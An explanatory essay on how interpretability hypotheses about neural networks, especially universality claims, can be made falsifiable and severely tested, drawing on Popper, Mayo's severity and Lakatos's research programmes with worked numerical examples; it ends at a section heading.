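# What makes an interpretability hypothesis falsifiable and severely tested

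## Universality claims and what they rule out

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts gradually until the network does some task well. Nobody writes down the method the network learns, so mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, tries to recover it by taking the trained network apart and working out what each piece contributes. Most such studies examine one network or a few. Whether their findings carry over to other networks depends on the universality claim, the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same internal parts.

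### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks, this function replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron of this kind with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 computes 6 − 4 and outputs 2. Given the inputs 1 and 4, it computes 2 − 4 and outputs 0. A neuron's output on a particular input is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next.

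A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because one neuron can respond to several different things, researchers also look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons (for example, three parts of one neuron's activation to one part of another's).

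A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a car neuron whose weights from the previous layer make it respond to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. Running the same training program with two different seeds produces networks with different weights that often perform about equally well.

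Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means removing or overwriting it and checking the output. If the car neuron responds to cars just as strongly after they set the wheel features to zero, its response did not depend on them.

Fraction of variance explained measures how well a proposed formula reproduces a set of measurements. Suppose a neuron's activations on four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a formula predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances of the activations from their average of 5 add up to 20. The formula explains 1 − 2/20, or 90%, of the variance.

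### Where the claim comes from

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The networks' accuracies were within a fifth of a percentage point of one another. For each neuron in the first network, the researchers searched the same layer of the second for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share without one was 17%, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% in the first through fifth convolutional layers, respectively.

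A neuron may lack a partner in another network only because one-to-one matching is too strict. If one network represents the range of human faces with six neurons and another represents the same range with five, one-to-one matching leaves a neuron without a partner. Li and colleagues therefore tried looser comparisons, predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other. This took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of neurons, and the researchers could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the fitting had failed. They concluded that networks share a core set of features and that each also has some of its own.

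Olah and colleagues widened the claim from neurons to circuits, and from seeds to architectures and tasks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This was the third of three claims they made deliberately speculative, because they thought a strong statement could be valuable even if it turned out to be false. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that curve neurons and neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture appear in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, which have quite different designs. Olah was much bolder in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, where he described networks with different data and architectures as "literally learning the same weights".

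Much of interpretability's research strategy depends on whether universality holds. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could compile once and consult for model after model. If universality is mostly false, they write, interpretability would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, consider whether findings transfer from small networks to large ones. Much detailed work uses toy models because people can analyze them by hand. Without universality, they argue, the field should focus on automated methods that work directly on the models people use.

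Chughtai and colleagues also distinguish strong from weak universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. In small networks trained on group multiplication, they found evidence for the weak form and against the strong form.

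The strong form is much easier to falsify than the weak form. A single pair of similarly trained networks with different circuits would refute it. The weak form allows for differences, and "somewhat arbitrarily" does not limit them. In the group-multiplication case, the mathematics supplies a finite list of building blocks, so a network that used anything else would have counted against the claim. Nobody has such a list for photographs or English text, so whatever circuits researchers find there can be said to follow an "underlying principle".

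### Four things to fix

Even the strong form of universality rules out very little until its defender specifies which models it covers, what share of those models and of their features must match, what counts as a match, and at what level of description the models are compared.

Li and colleagues varied only the starting weights. Olah and colleagues compared architectures and also looked at networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. If two networks with different architectures fail to match, that counts against a universality claim that covers different architectures, but not against one limited to different starting weights. This is reasonable if researchers specified beforehand which networks their claim covers. Otherwise a defender can always say afterward that the mismatched network was not trained similarly enough.

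If a universality claim doesn't specify what share of features must recur, "networks learn similar features" is true even if only one feature recurs in two networks. The figures from Li and colleagues could support very different claims about similarity, since by their 0.5 cut-off, 83% of first-layer neurons have a counterpart in the other network and 8% of fourth-layer neurons do.

Moving that cut-off would change both numbers, and correlation may be the wrong measure anyway. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could correlate highly and still be importantly different features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that we also need a metric to define precision.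 Comparing two networks also requires both a scale of precision and a metric.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level the physical or numerical details. Universality is easy to satisfy at the computational level, where two networks that both label dogs correctly agree simply because training succeeded. It can't be expected to hold at the implementation level because, as Li and colleagues observe, shuffling the neurons within a layer along with their connections gives a different list of weights that computes the same thing. The claims worth testing are about algorithms, and some of these are more demanding than others. For example, the claim that two networks both assemble curve detectors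 out of smaller curve detectors is more demanding than the claim that both detect curves.

Take the sentence "models learn similar features". With the four things filled in, it could become any of these (the thresholds are only illustrative):

1. *Two classifiers of the kind Li and colleagues used, trained on the same photographs from different seeds, match neuron by neuron: in every convolutional layer, at least 80% of the neurons in one have a partner in the other with a correlation above 0.5.* One layer in which more than 20% lack a partner refutes this.
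2. *Every convolutional network that reaches 55% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs contains a family of neurons that respond to curves in all orientations and stay quiet for straight lines and sharp corners.* One network above that accuracy without such a family refutes this, provided the search would have found the family had it been there.
3. *Of 50 networks that differ only in seed, at least 45 build their curve neurons as InceptionV1 does, with positive weights from earlier curve neurons of similar orientation and negative weights from those of opposite orientation.* Six networks that build them some other way, or have none, refute this.

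The first claim is already false. It holds up in the first layer, where 17% of neurons lacked a partner, but fails in the other four. The second is a stricter version of Olah and colleagues' claim that curve neurons appear in "every non-trivial vision model we've carefully examined". It replaces "non-trivial" with an accuracy figure, since any network without curve neurons could otherwise be dismissed as trivial. The third is about circuits and could be false even if the second is true, since two networks may compute the same feature in different ways. The three claims are not interchangeable, but evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for "universality" in general.

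### Demands for falsifiability within the field

A claim is falsifiable, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too little on falsifiable hypotheses. They illustrated this with several versions of one hypothesis. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function" is very weak, because nobody can say what it would mean for it to be false. A weak version predicts that, if selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. That prediction could fail in principle, but there is no baseline for how many would appear by chance, and such neurons might exist without mattering. An average version predicts that ablating selective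 neurons lowers accuracy.

The strong version predicts that ablating a neuron selective for a specific feature, such as curves, will reduce accuracy on images that contain the feature, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis with an incompatible prediction. If networks rely more on directions spread across many neurons, ablating such a direction should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

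The sightings of curve neurons in four architectures are weak evidence for universality. They show that these neurons exist in several places, but not how often a similar search would turn up a lookalike. Olah and colleagues describe what stronger evidence would require: characterising several features, showing that those features and not merely correlated ones form in many models, then showing the same pattern of weights between them. They also call circuits "very much falsifiable", since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They are right, but this tests an account of one circuit in one network, and that account could pass even if universality is false.

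Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. They hold that a valid mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself rather than the software around it ("model-level"), refer to real entities inside the network ("ontic"), trace a chain of causes without gaps, and be falsifiable, meaning that it yields testable predictions. An unfalsifiable account of a network therefore falls outside the field.

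Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), gives a way to measure how much a claim rules out. It defines an explanation's precision as the average log-probability that the explanation would assign to the data if it were true. Suppose we divide the possible share of matched neurons into ten equal bands. A claim that treats every band as equally likely has a precision of log(1/10), about −2.3. A claim that puts all its probability on the top band has a precision of log 1, or 0, the highest possible, and any share below 90% would refute it.

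The same paper proposes that explanations should be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation *E* qualifies if it is at a local maximum of log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), where Acc(*E*) is the probability it gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity, so no small edit improves the fit by more than it adds complexity. The claim "Networks learn the same features, except the ones with unusual layer sizes" fits one awkward result better than the original claim did, but the exception makes it more complex. The formula uses only data already collected, so a patch that improves the fit enough will pass. It doesn't measure whether the patched claim predicts anything new, which is central to Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes.

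In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable (targeted tests or interventions could prove them wrong), reproducible (the same mechanism appears across runs and under small disturbances) and predictive (they anticipate unobserved behaviour). They grade four families of methods against these standards. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Concept bottleneck models must base their decisions on concepts that experts have labelled. Attention-based explanations show how heavily a model weighs each part of its input, and probing trains a simple classifier to recover some property from activations.

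| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

No method meets all three standards. The grades are judgements, and Lee and colleagues argue the one for SAEs at much greater length than the one for probing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give SAE explanations full marks for falsifiability, but they ask whether an explanation yields predictions that someone could check. Lee and colleagues also want a stable causal unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. They cite a "refusal" feature, found using chat-formatted text, that failed to carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

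The middle column may matter most for universality. If a method does not find the same features twice in one network, its failure to find them in a second network is little evidence about either network.

### How a hypothesis can avoid every test

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, considers the related idea that networks represent features as directions. Smith distinguishes a weak version, in which networks represent some or many features this way, from a strong version, in which they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is good. But finding more such directions adds little support for the strong version, because that version also covers features researchers have not yet found.

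Adherents of the strong version protect it by how they interpret failures. Suppose a language model can recite a fact, but an SAE trained on that model has no direction for it. The model may store the fact in some other form. Smith gives the chess program AlphaZero as a plausible example, since it may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, without storing the reason anywhere. Someone who takes the strong version for granted concludes instead that the dictionary was too small and trains a larger one, and they can repeat this indefinitely. At the limit, the dictionary could have a separate direction for every item of data, which would make it complete but explain nothing. Smith adds that few researchers may endorse the strong version when they see it spelled out, even though their methods assume it. People who hold a hypothesis in that way never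 specify what would make them give it up.

In the discussion under the post, Smith agreed that it is hard to design an experiment that tests the idea in isolation, and thought that finding a testable strong version should be more of a research priority. Smith later wished the title had said that the hypothesis *is* wrong. The objection is conceptual and could have been made before anyone ran an experiment, which is odd for an empirical hypothesis. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one can ask how the feature understands the concept, and so on without end. Smith thinks this regress refutes versions of the hypothesis in which each feature also has a single human-readable meaning.

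*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026) offers a version of the hypothesis that is easier to refute. It predicts that an SAE should recover a growing set of stable features as its dictionary grows. If larger dictionaries kept failing to preserve the features found by smaller ones, that would count against the theory, so increasing dictionary size now tests the hypothesis instead of protecting it from refutation. The prediction held in SAEs trained on two large embedding models, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. The paper also makes a universality claim, predicting that SAEs trained on different embedding models recover shared features, and reports evidence for it. How much this claim rules out depends on how many features have to recur and how closely they have to match.

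## Two accounts of when evidence counts

Popper wanted scientists to say in advance which observations would make them give up a theory. This is easy for a claim like "all swans are white", because one black swan contradicts it. It is harder for hypotheses about the inside of a neural network, which rarely predict an observation without other assumptions.

### Duhem's problem

Suppose a universality claim implies that a newly trained image classifier contains curve neurons. A researcher looks for them and finds none. The prediction depended on the claim, but it also depended on the search method being able to find curve neurons, on the network having trained for long enough, and on the code being free of mistakes. These are auxiliary assumptions, things other than the hypothesis that must hold for the prediction to follow. The argument from the failed search goes like this:

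1. If the hypothesis and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the researcher will find curve neurons.
2. The researcher did not find them.
3. So the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions are not all true.

Logic does not determine which of them to drop. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed this out at the start of the twentieth century, and philosophers call it Duhem's problem. Established sciences have it too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, an astronomer cannot predict what will appear in the night sky from Newton's laws alone. The astronomer also needs the positions, masses and velocities of the bodies involved, and any of these could be wrong.

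Imre Lakatos illustrated the problem with an invented astronomer in his essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). A planet strays from the path Newton's theory predicts, so the astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find no such planet, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, and he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is testable, but when one fails, he gives up only an auxiliary assumption and keeps Newton's theory. Lakatos concluded that even Newton's theory may rule out no observable state of affairs.

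Popper knew about this difficulty and answered that scientists must decide, for the purposes of a test, which theories to treat as settled background. If a radio telescope shows a distant star's planets in positions that contradict a theory of gravity, the result counts against that theory only if scientists take the theory of radio optics for granted. That decision can be mistaken, so a theory they declare falsified may still be true. Interpretability researchers make the same kind of decision when they treat a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as an accurate list of a model's features.

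### Severity

Popper also held that observations support a theory only if they come from severe tests, by which he meant serious attempts to refute it. But he denied that surviving such tests makes a theory reliable. He thought we know only that a surviving theory may be true. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, blames the lack of progress among Popper's followers on their failure to justify their own standards.

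The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo keeps the demand for severe tests but defines severity by the probability that a test would have exposed an error. She developed the account in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and returned to it in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). In *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, Roberts (2013) identifies two core commitments in the 1996 book, that all scientific evidence takes the form of severe tests and that a severe test must have low error probabilities.

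Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, state two conditions. A hypothesis *H* passes a severe test *T* with data *x* if:

- **S-1:** *x* agrees with *H*, and
- **S-2:** if *H* were false, *T* would very probably have given a result that fits *H* worse than *x*.

The first condition is easy to meet. A student's high exam score agrees with the claim that she has mastered the material, but it is poor evidence of mastery if nearly everyone who took the exam scored as high. It is good evidence if students who had not mastered most of the material would almost never score that high.

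For simple statistical tests, severity has a formula. Mayo and Spanos consider 100 measurements from a population with an unknown mean μ, which could be the concentration of lead in people's blood. The measurements have a standard deviation of 2, so the average of 100 of them typically falls within about 2/√100 = 0.2 of μ. The test reports that μ exceeds 12 if the sample average is above 12.4. Suppose the average comes out at 12.3, so that the test reports no excess. For the claim that μ is at most some value μ₁, the severity is

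SEV(μ ≤ μ₁) = P(sample average > 12.3, if μ = μ₁) = P(*Z* > (12.3 − μ₁)/0.2),

where *Z* follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The claim is false for every μ above μ₁. It is hardest to catch when μ is only just above, which is why the calculation uses μ₁ itself.

Mayo and Spanos imagine a "Ms. Rosy" who infers from the negative result that μ is at most 12.1. This claim has a severity of P(*Z* > 1) = 0.16. She would have had a result this low 84% of the time even if μ were 12.1, so the test gives her little reason to rule out slightly higher values. But the same result is excellent evidence that μ is at most 13, a claim with a severity of 0.9997. At a severity of 0.95, the result rules out values above 12.63.

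Statisticians already had a measure called power, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. They calculate it before seeing the data, so it is the same for every negative result. The test above has a power of only 0.17 against a true mean of 12.2. But if the sample average had been 11.8, the claim that μ is at most 12.2 would have passed with a severity of 0.98, because a mean above 12.2 would nearly always have produced a higher average.

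Severity therefore depends on the test, the result and the claim. An average of 12.3 gives some claims a high severity and others a very low one. The claim that μ is at most 12.2 has a severity of 0.31 if the average is 12.3 and 0.69 if it is 12.1. These numbers measure how "well probed" a hypothesis is, in Mayo and Spanos's phrase, not the probability that it is true. Calculating that probability would require a prior probability, which is how likely the hypothesis was before the data came in, and Mayo and Spanos want to judge evidence without one.

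### Ten seeds

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain kind of network learns mechanism M on more than 80% of seeds. The researcher trains ten networks with different seeds, and a detector finds M in all ten. A detector is any procedure that decides whether a network contains a given feature or circuit. Assume first that the detector never errs.

If the claim is false, at most 80% of seeds learn M, so the chance that all ten networks have it is at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The severity is the probability that the test would then have given a less favourable result, which is at least 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. With three seeds it would be 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, because all three networks would have M about half the time if exactly 80% of seeds learned it.

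Now suppose the detector always finds M where it exists, but also fires on half of the networks that lack it. If 80% of networks have M, the detector fires on that 80% and on half of the remaining 20%, or 90% in total. The chance of ten positives rises to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and the severity falls to 0.65.

| Result | Detector | Severity of "more than 80%" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | never errs | 0.89 |
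| 9 of 10 | never errs | 0.62 |
| 3 of 3 | never errs | 0.49 |
| 10 of 10 | fires on half of networks without M | 0.65 |
| 10 of 10 | fires on every network | 0 |

Severity also depends on the claim. If a perfect detector returns ten positives, the claim that more than half of seeds learn M has a severity of 0.999, and the claim that more than 95% do has a severity of 0.40. The claim that at most 80% do has a severity of 0, because no result could have fitted it worse. Its opposite, that more than 80% do, has a severity of 0.89. These two severities add up to 0.89, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1.

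These calculations assume that the detector's errors on different networks are independent, which may not be true in interpretability. If every network learns some other mechanism that the detector always mistakes for M, every result will be positive however many networks the researcher trains, so the test has no severity against that error.

Severity also helps with Duhem's problem. Mayo and Cox (2006) ask how scientists can assign blame for an anomaly correctly. One way is to test the auxiliary assumptions separately. Before blaming the universality claim for the missing curve neurons, a researcher could build networks that contain curve neurons and run the search on them. If the search finds the neurons in 95 networks out of 100, it is hard to blame the search for finding none elsewhere. Merely reporting that nothing seemed wrong with the search would repeat Ms. Rosy's mistake, unless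 the check was likely to expose a fault.

### Research programmes

Lakatos was more interested in what scientists do after a prediction fails. He observed that they often keep the theory, and he thought they were often right to. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

According to Lakatos, scientists work within research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree not to give up, such as Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. They surround the core with a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust or replace when a prediction fails. A programme also includes a plan for improving the belt, which Lakatos called its positive heuristic. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed sun. He then let the sun move,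 added more planets, treated the planets as balls instead of points, and included their pull on one another. He knew the early versions were false, so refuting one would have told him little. Toy models in interpretability are in a similar position if their builders have a plan for extending them to larger networks.

Universality can be seen as a programme of this kind. Its hard core is the idea that training on similar tasks leads networks to the same features and circuits. The belt includes the detector, the measure used for matching, and decisions about which networks count as similarly trained. A researcher who finds a mismatch can change any of these and keep the core.

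To separate good adjustments from bad ones, Lakatos looked at the whole series of theories that the adjustments produce. In the part of the essay excerpted as *Science as Successful Prediction*, he calls a series theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some new, unexpected fact. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return, and it reappeared in 1758, much as he had said. A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. Lakatos required new predictions at every step but successes only now and then, because a good programme may go through a long run of failures.

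His history of William Prout's theory shows how long such a run can be. In 1815, Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and the theory's defenders blamed impure samples and worked on better methods of purification. These methods removed some of the anomalies but not all of them, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas pronounced the theory "without foundations". Both sides were assuming that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. In the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that this is false: ordinary chlorine, for instance, is a mixture of two kinds of atom that behave alike in chemical reactions and have weights close to 35 and 37. Prout's defenders had been right to blame the samples, though it took a century to find out why. (Lakatos admitted tidying up this history. Prout himself denied that there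 were any anomalies.)

Lakatos distinguished three kinds of ad hoc rescue. Suppose an eleventh network, trained like the other ten, turns out to lack M.

- **A rescue that predicts nothing new.** The researcher calls the eleventh seed a fluke and leaves it there.
- **A rescue whose new predictions all fail.** The researcher says that the network needed more training, but M still does not appear after ten times as many steps.
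- **A rescue that predicts something new and true, but has no basis in the programme's ideas.** The researcher finds that networks lack M at learning rates between 0.003 and 0.004, and new runs confirm it. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) Nothing in the account of M explains why, and the next exception will need a patch of its own.

If M did appear with more training, the second rescue would be progressive, but nobody could have told this from its wording. Similarly, the previous section's patched claim, "networks learn the same features, except the ones with unusual layer sizes", is progressive if it correctly predicts which new networks will differ and the theory gives the reason for the exception.

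### Counterexamples in mathematics

Lakatos studied responses to counterexamples earlier, in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), a dialogue set in a mathematics class. The class discusses the conjecture that, for every polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student then offers a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

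Monster-barring keeps the conjecture by denying that the apparent counterexample is a polyhedron. Someone who finds a vision network without curve neurons and replies that it isn't a "non-trivial" vision model is doing the same thing. Exception-barring accepts the counterexample and restricts the conjecture to safer cases, such as solids without holes or hollows. This may exclude cases where the conjecture was true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it can still satisfy the formula if each of its two pierced sides is counted as a single ring-shaped face (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). Repeated restrictions end in the tautology that the formula holds for all the polyhedra for which it holds.

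Concept-stretching changes what a word covers. In the dialogue, critics stretch "polyhedron" to include objects that nobody had in mind when they stated the conjecture. Defenders of a claim can stretch words too. If a network has no curve neurons, someone who claimed it did might count a direction spread across 50 neurons as a "curve neuron". Stretching a concept is not always a mistake. Rutherford's school stretched the concept of a pure element, and Lakatos praised the change as highly creative.

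In lemma-incorporation, the mathematician finds the step of the proof, or lemma, that the counterexample violates and makes it a condition of the theorem. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof of the conjecture imagines that the solid is made of rubber, removes one face and stretches the rest out flat. A picture frame cannot be flattened in this way, so the improved theorem covers only solids that can be. If a counterexample contradicts the conclusion but none of the stated steps, the proof has a hidden lemma that the mathematician has to find.

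The same method can work for universality. Suppose the argument for curve neurons is that photographs contain many curved edges, and that detecting these helps a network tell objects apart. If the network without curve neurons was trained on pictures of brick walls, the argument fails at its first step. The improved claim covers only networks whose training images contain useful curves, and it predicts that curve neurons will appear if such images are added to the training data. Of the four responses, this is the most likely to lead to a new test. But it needs an argument with separate steps, which a list of networks where people have seen curve neurons does not provide.

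### Where the two accounts conflict

Mayo judges single tests and Lakatos judges series of theories, so they can reach different verdicts on the same result. Suppose a perfect detector had found M in only 2 of the 10 networks. If the claim that at least 80% of seeds learn M were true, a result this low would occur less than once in ten thousand experiments. On Mayo's account, the researcher can infer with very high severity that the claim is false, whether or not anyone has a better one. But Lakatos wrote that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". Until then, he counts a failed prediction only as an anomaly, and he holds that every research programme has anomalies.

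Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish narrow claims from the general ideas behind them. "More than 80% of seeds learn M" is a narrow claim about one kind of network. In Lakatos's terms it belongs to the protective belt, so universality researchers could give it up and keep their core idea. It also suits Mayo's method, because if it is false, the share is 80% or less, which fixes how probable each result is. The general idea that similar training produces similar circuits could be false in countless ways, and nobody can say how probable ten matches would be across all of them. Roberts asks whether Mayo's account can handle high-level theories at all. Mayo and Spanos themselves warn against inferring a theory from a statistical result just because the theory would explain it. For instance, a high average blood lead level does not show where the lead came from.

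Lakatos distrusted statistical testing as practised in the social sciences. He suspected that its main use was to produce "phoney corroborations", and cited the psychologist Paul Meehl's complaint that better experiments in psychology usually make it easier for a theory to pass. This happens when a theory predicts only that there will be some difference, since a large enough sample will detect even a trivial one. The claim that two networks' features match better than chance has the same weakness, because with thousands of neurons to compare, a slight excess over chance is enough to confirm it. Severe testing partly remedies this, because it requires working out how large a match the data warrant. But it does not detect a programme sustained by a series of unrelated patches if each patch passes a severe test, so one also has to examine the series as a whole.

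### Whether predictions must be new

Lakatos gave credit only for predicting new facts, and at first he meant facts that nobody yet knew. This oddly denied Einstein credit for explaining the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment, which counts a known fact as novel if the research programme's core was not designed to explain it.

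For Mayo, novelty matters only if it affects severity. Data used to construct a hypothesis can sometimes also support it, contrary to a common intuition that Mayo (2011) examines in *Some Surprising Facts About (the problem of) Surprising Facts*. If a researcher measures the accuracy of four networks and reports that their average is 61%, the claim comes straight from the data, but a careful calculation would be very unlikely to get the average wrong. For Mayo and Spanos, how a researcher arrived at a claim matters only if it made the test less able to catch the error in question.

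Reporting only the best result of a search can make a test less severe. Suppose the researcher with ten networks had looked for 20 different mechanisms and reported only the one that appeared in all ten. If each of the 20 were present in exactly 80% of networks, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would score ten out of ten is 1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)²⁰, or 0.90. The severity of the reported claim falls from 0.89 to 0.10, although the data on that mechanism are the same.

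A follower of Lakatos can reply that this correction requires knowing about the other 19. Papers rarely list every mechanism the researchers looked for and dropped, and the researchers may not remember them all. If they commit to one mechanism and then test for it in ten newly trained networks, the earlier search no longer matters. Mayo seems to be right about why new predictions are valuable, but when nobody recorded the search, requiring one may be the only practical way to get a severe test.

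### How long to wait

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos allowed a degenerating programme to recover but never said how long it could take. In an essay in the same volume, Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the start of a much longer advance. But he added that a time limit is open to nearly the same objection as rejecting theories at once: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

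Lakatos replied that his standards were for appraising programmes and did not tell scientists what to work on. He allowed scientists to stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted publicly that it was doing badly. Feyerabend thought Lakatos had conceded the argument, because standards that never require anyone to do anything are hard to tell apart from having no standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and considers the problem still open.

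The encyclopedia also describes an appraisal that later evidence undermined. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that attempts to explain differences in IQ between groups by their environments were a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that average scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next within the same populations, which heredity could not explain. Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, but they are a good reason not to treat "degenerating" as a final verdict. A research group can still set its own deadline for a rescue to produce a successful prediction. The deadline will be a convention, and it will sometimes end work on a true idea, as any reasonable deadline would have done with Prout's theory.

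### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians measure the support for a hypothesis by how the data change its probability. They object that a claim can pass a fairly severe test and still be very unlikely. Suppose that, before the experiment with ten seeds, there was a 1% chance that every seed learns M and a 99% chance that exactly 80% do. Ten positives are certain in the first case and have a probability of 0.107 in the second. After ten positives, the probability that more than 80% of seeds learn M is, by Bayes's theorem, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.107), or about 9%. The severity of the same claim is 0.89, so it would be badly misleading to read severity as a degree of confidence here.

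Mayo replies that severity was never meant as a degree of confidence, and that the Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability that scientists seldom have. The 1% might be the share of true claims in some larger collection, such as all published universality claims, but that share does not measure how well this experiment probed this claim. Mayo and Spanos add that prior probabilities chosen to be "objective" have problems and paradoxes of their own. Severe testers also reject the view that a low long-run error rate is enough to justify an inference, as the review of Mayo's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. They require the test to have been capable of finding the error in the case at hand.

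Both sides have a point, because the two numbers serve different purposes. A reader needs the severity to judge whether an experiment could have exposed a false claim. A laboratory about to spend a year building on the claim also needs to consider how plausible the claim was before the experiment, even if it can't put an exact figure on that.

*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that if researchers accept every claim whose severity reaches a threshold, that threshold has to rise with the sample size for the method to converge on the truth. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.95 and exactly 80% of seeds learn M. Researchers will wrongly accept "more than 80%" in up to one experiment in twenty, and adding seeds will not bring that rate down towards zero. This is more of a problem for using severity as an automatic rule of acceptance than for using it to compare how hard different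 tests were to pass.

### Severe tests in interpretability

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues brought Mayo's idea into interpretability in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024). They want researchers to ask how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is absent. In the ten-seed example, this likelihood accounts for the difference between a severity of 0.89 and one of 0.65.

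Vilas and colleagues' running example is how a language model recalls that Paris is the capital of France. One hypothesis is that certain middle layers work as a memory, in which one set of weights recognises the subject "France" and a matching set makes facts about France more likely in the output. If so, some vectors in the first set should respond strongly to the subject, and their partners in the second set should promote the right facts. They say that such predictions should at least differ from what one would expect in an untrained model. Researchers should also check whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same observations.

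Several studies located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model. Later work found that this did not imply, as it had seemed to, that changing those layers would be an effective way to edit the facts. The evidence that the layers mattered was compatible with more than one account of what they did, so it did not severely test any particular account.

Vilas and colleagues also recommend testing interpretability methods on systems whose design researchers already know. If someone builds 100 networks without M and the detector fires on 50 of them, its false-positive rate is about one half, and researchers can use that rate to work out how much evidence ten positives provide. The paper is a proposal and does not measure this rate for any existing method. Building networks with known mechanisms takes effort, but an untrained network is easy to make and has not learned any mechanism.

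## Methods that give convincing results on untrained networks

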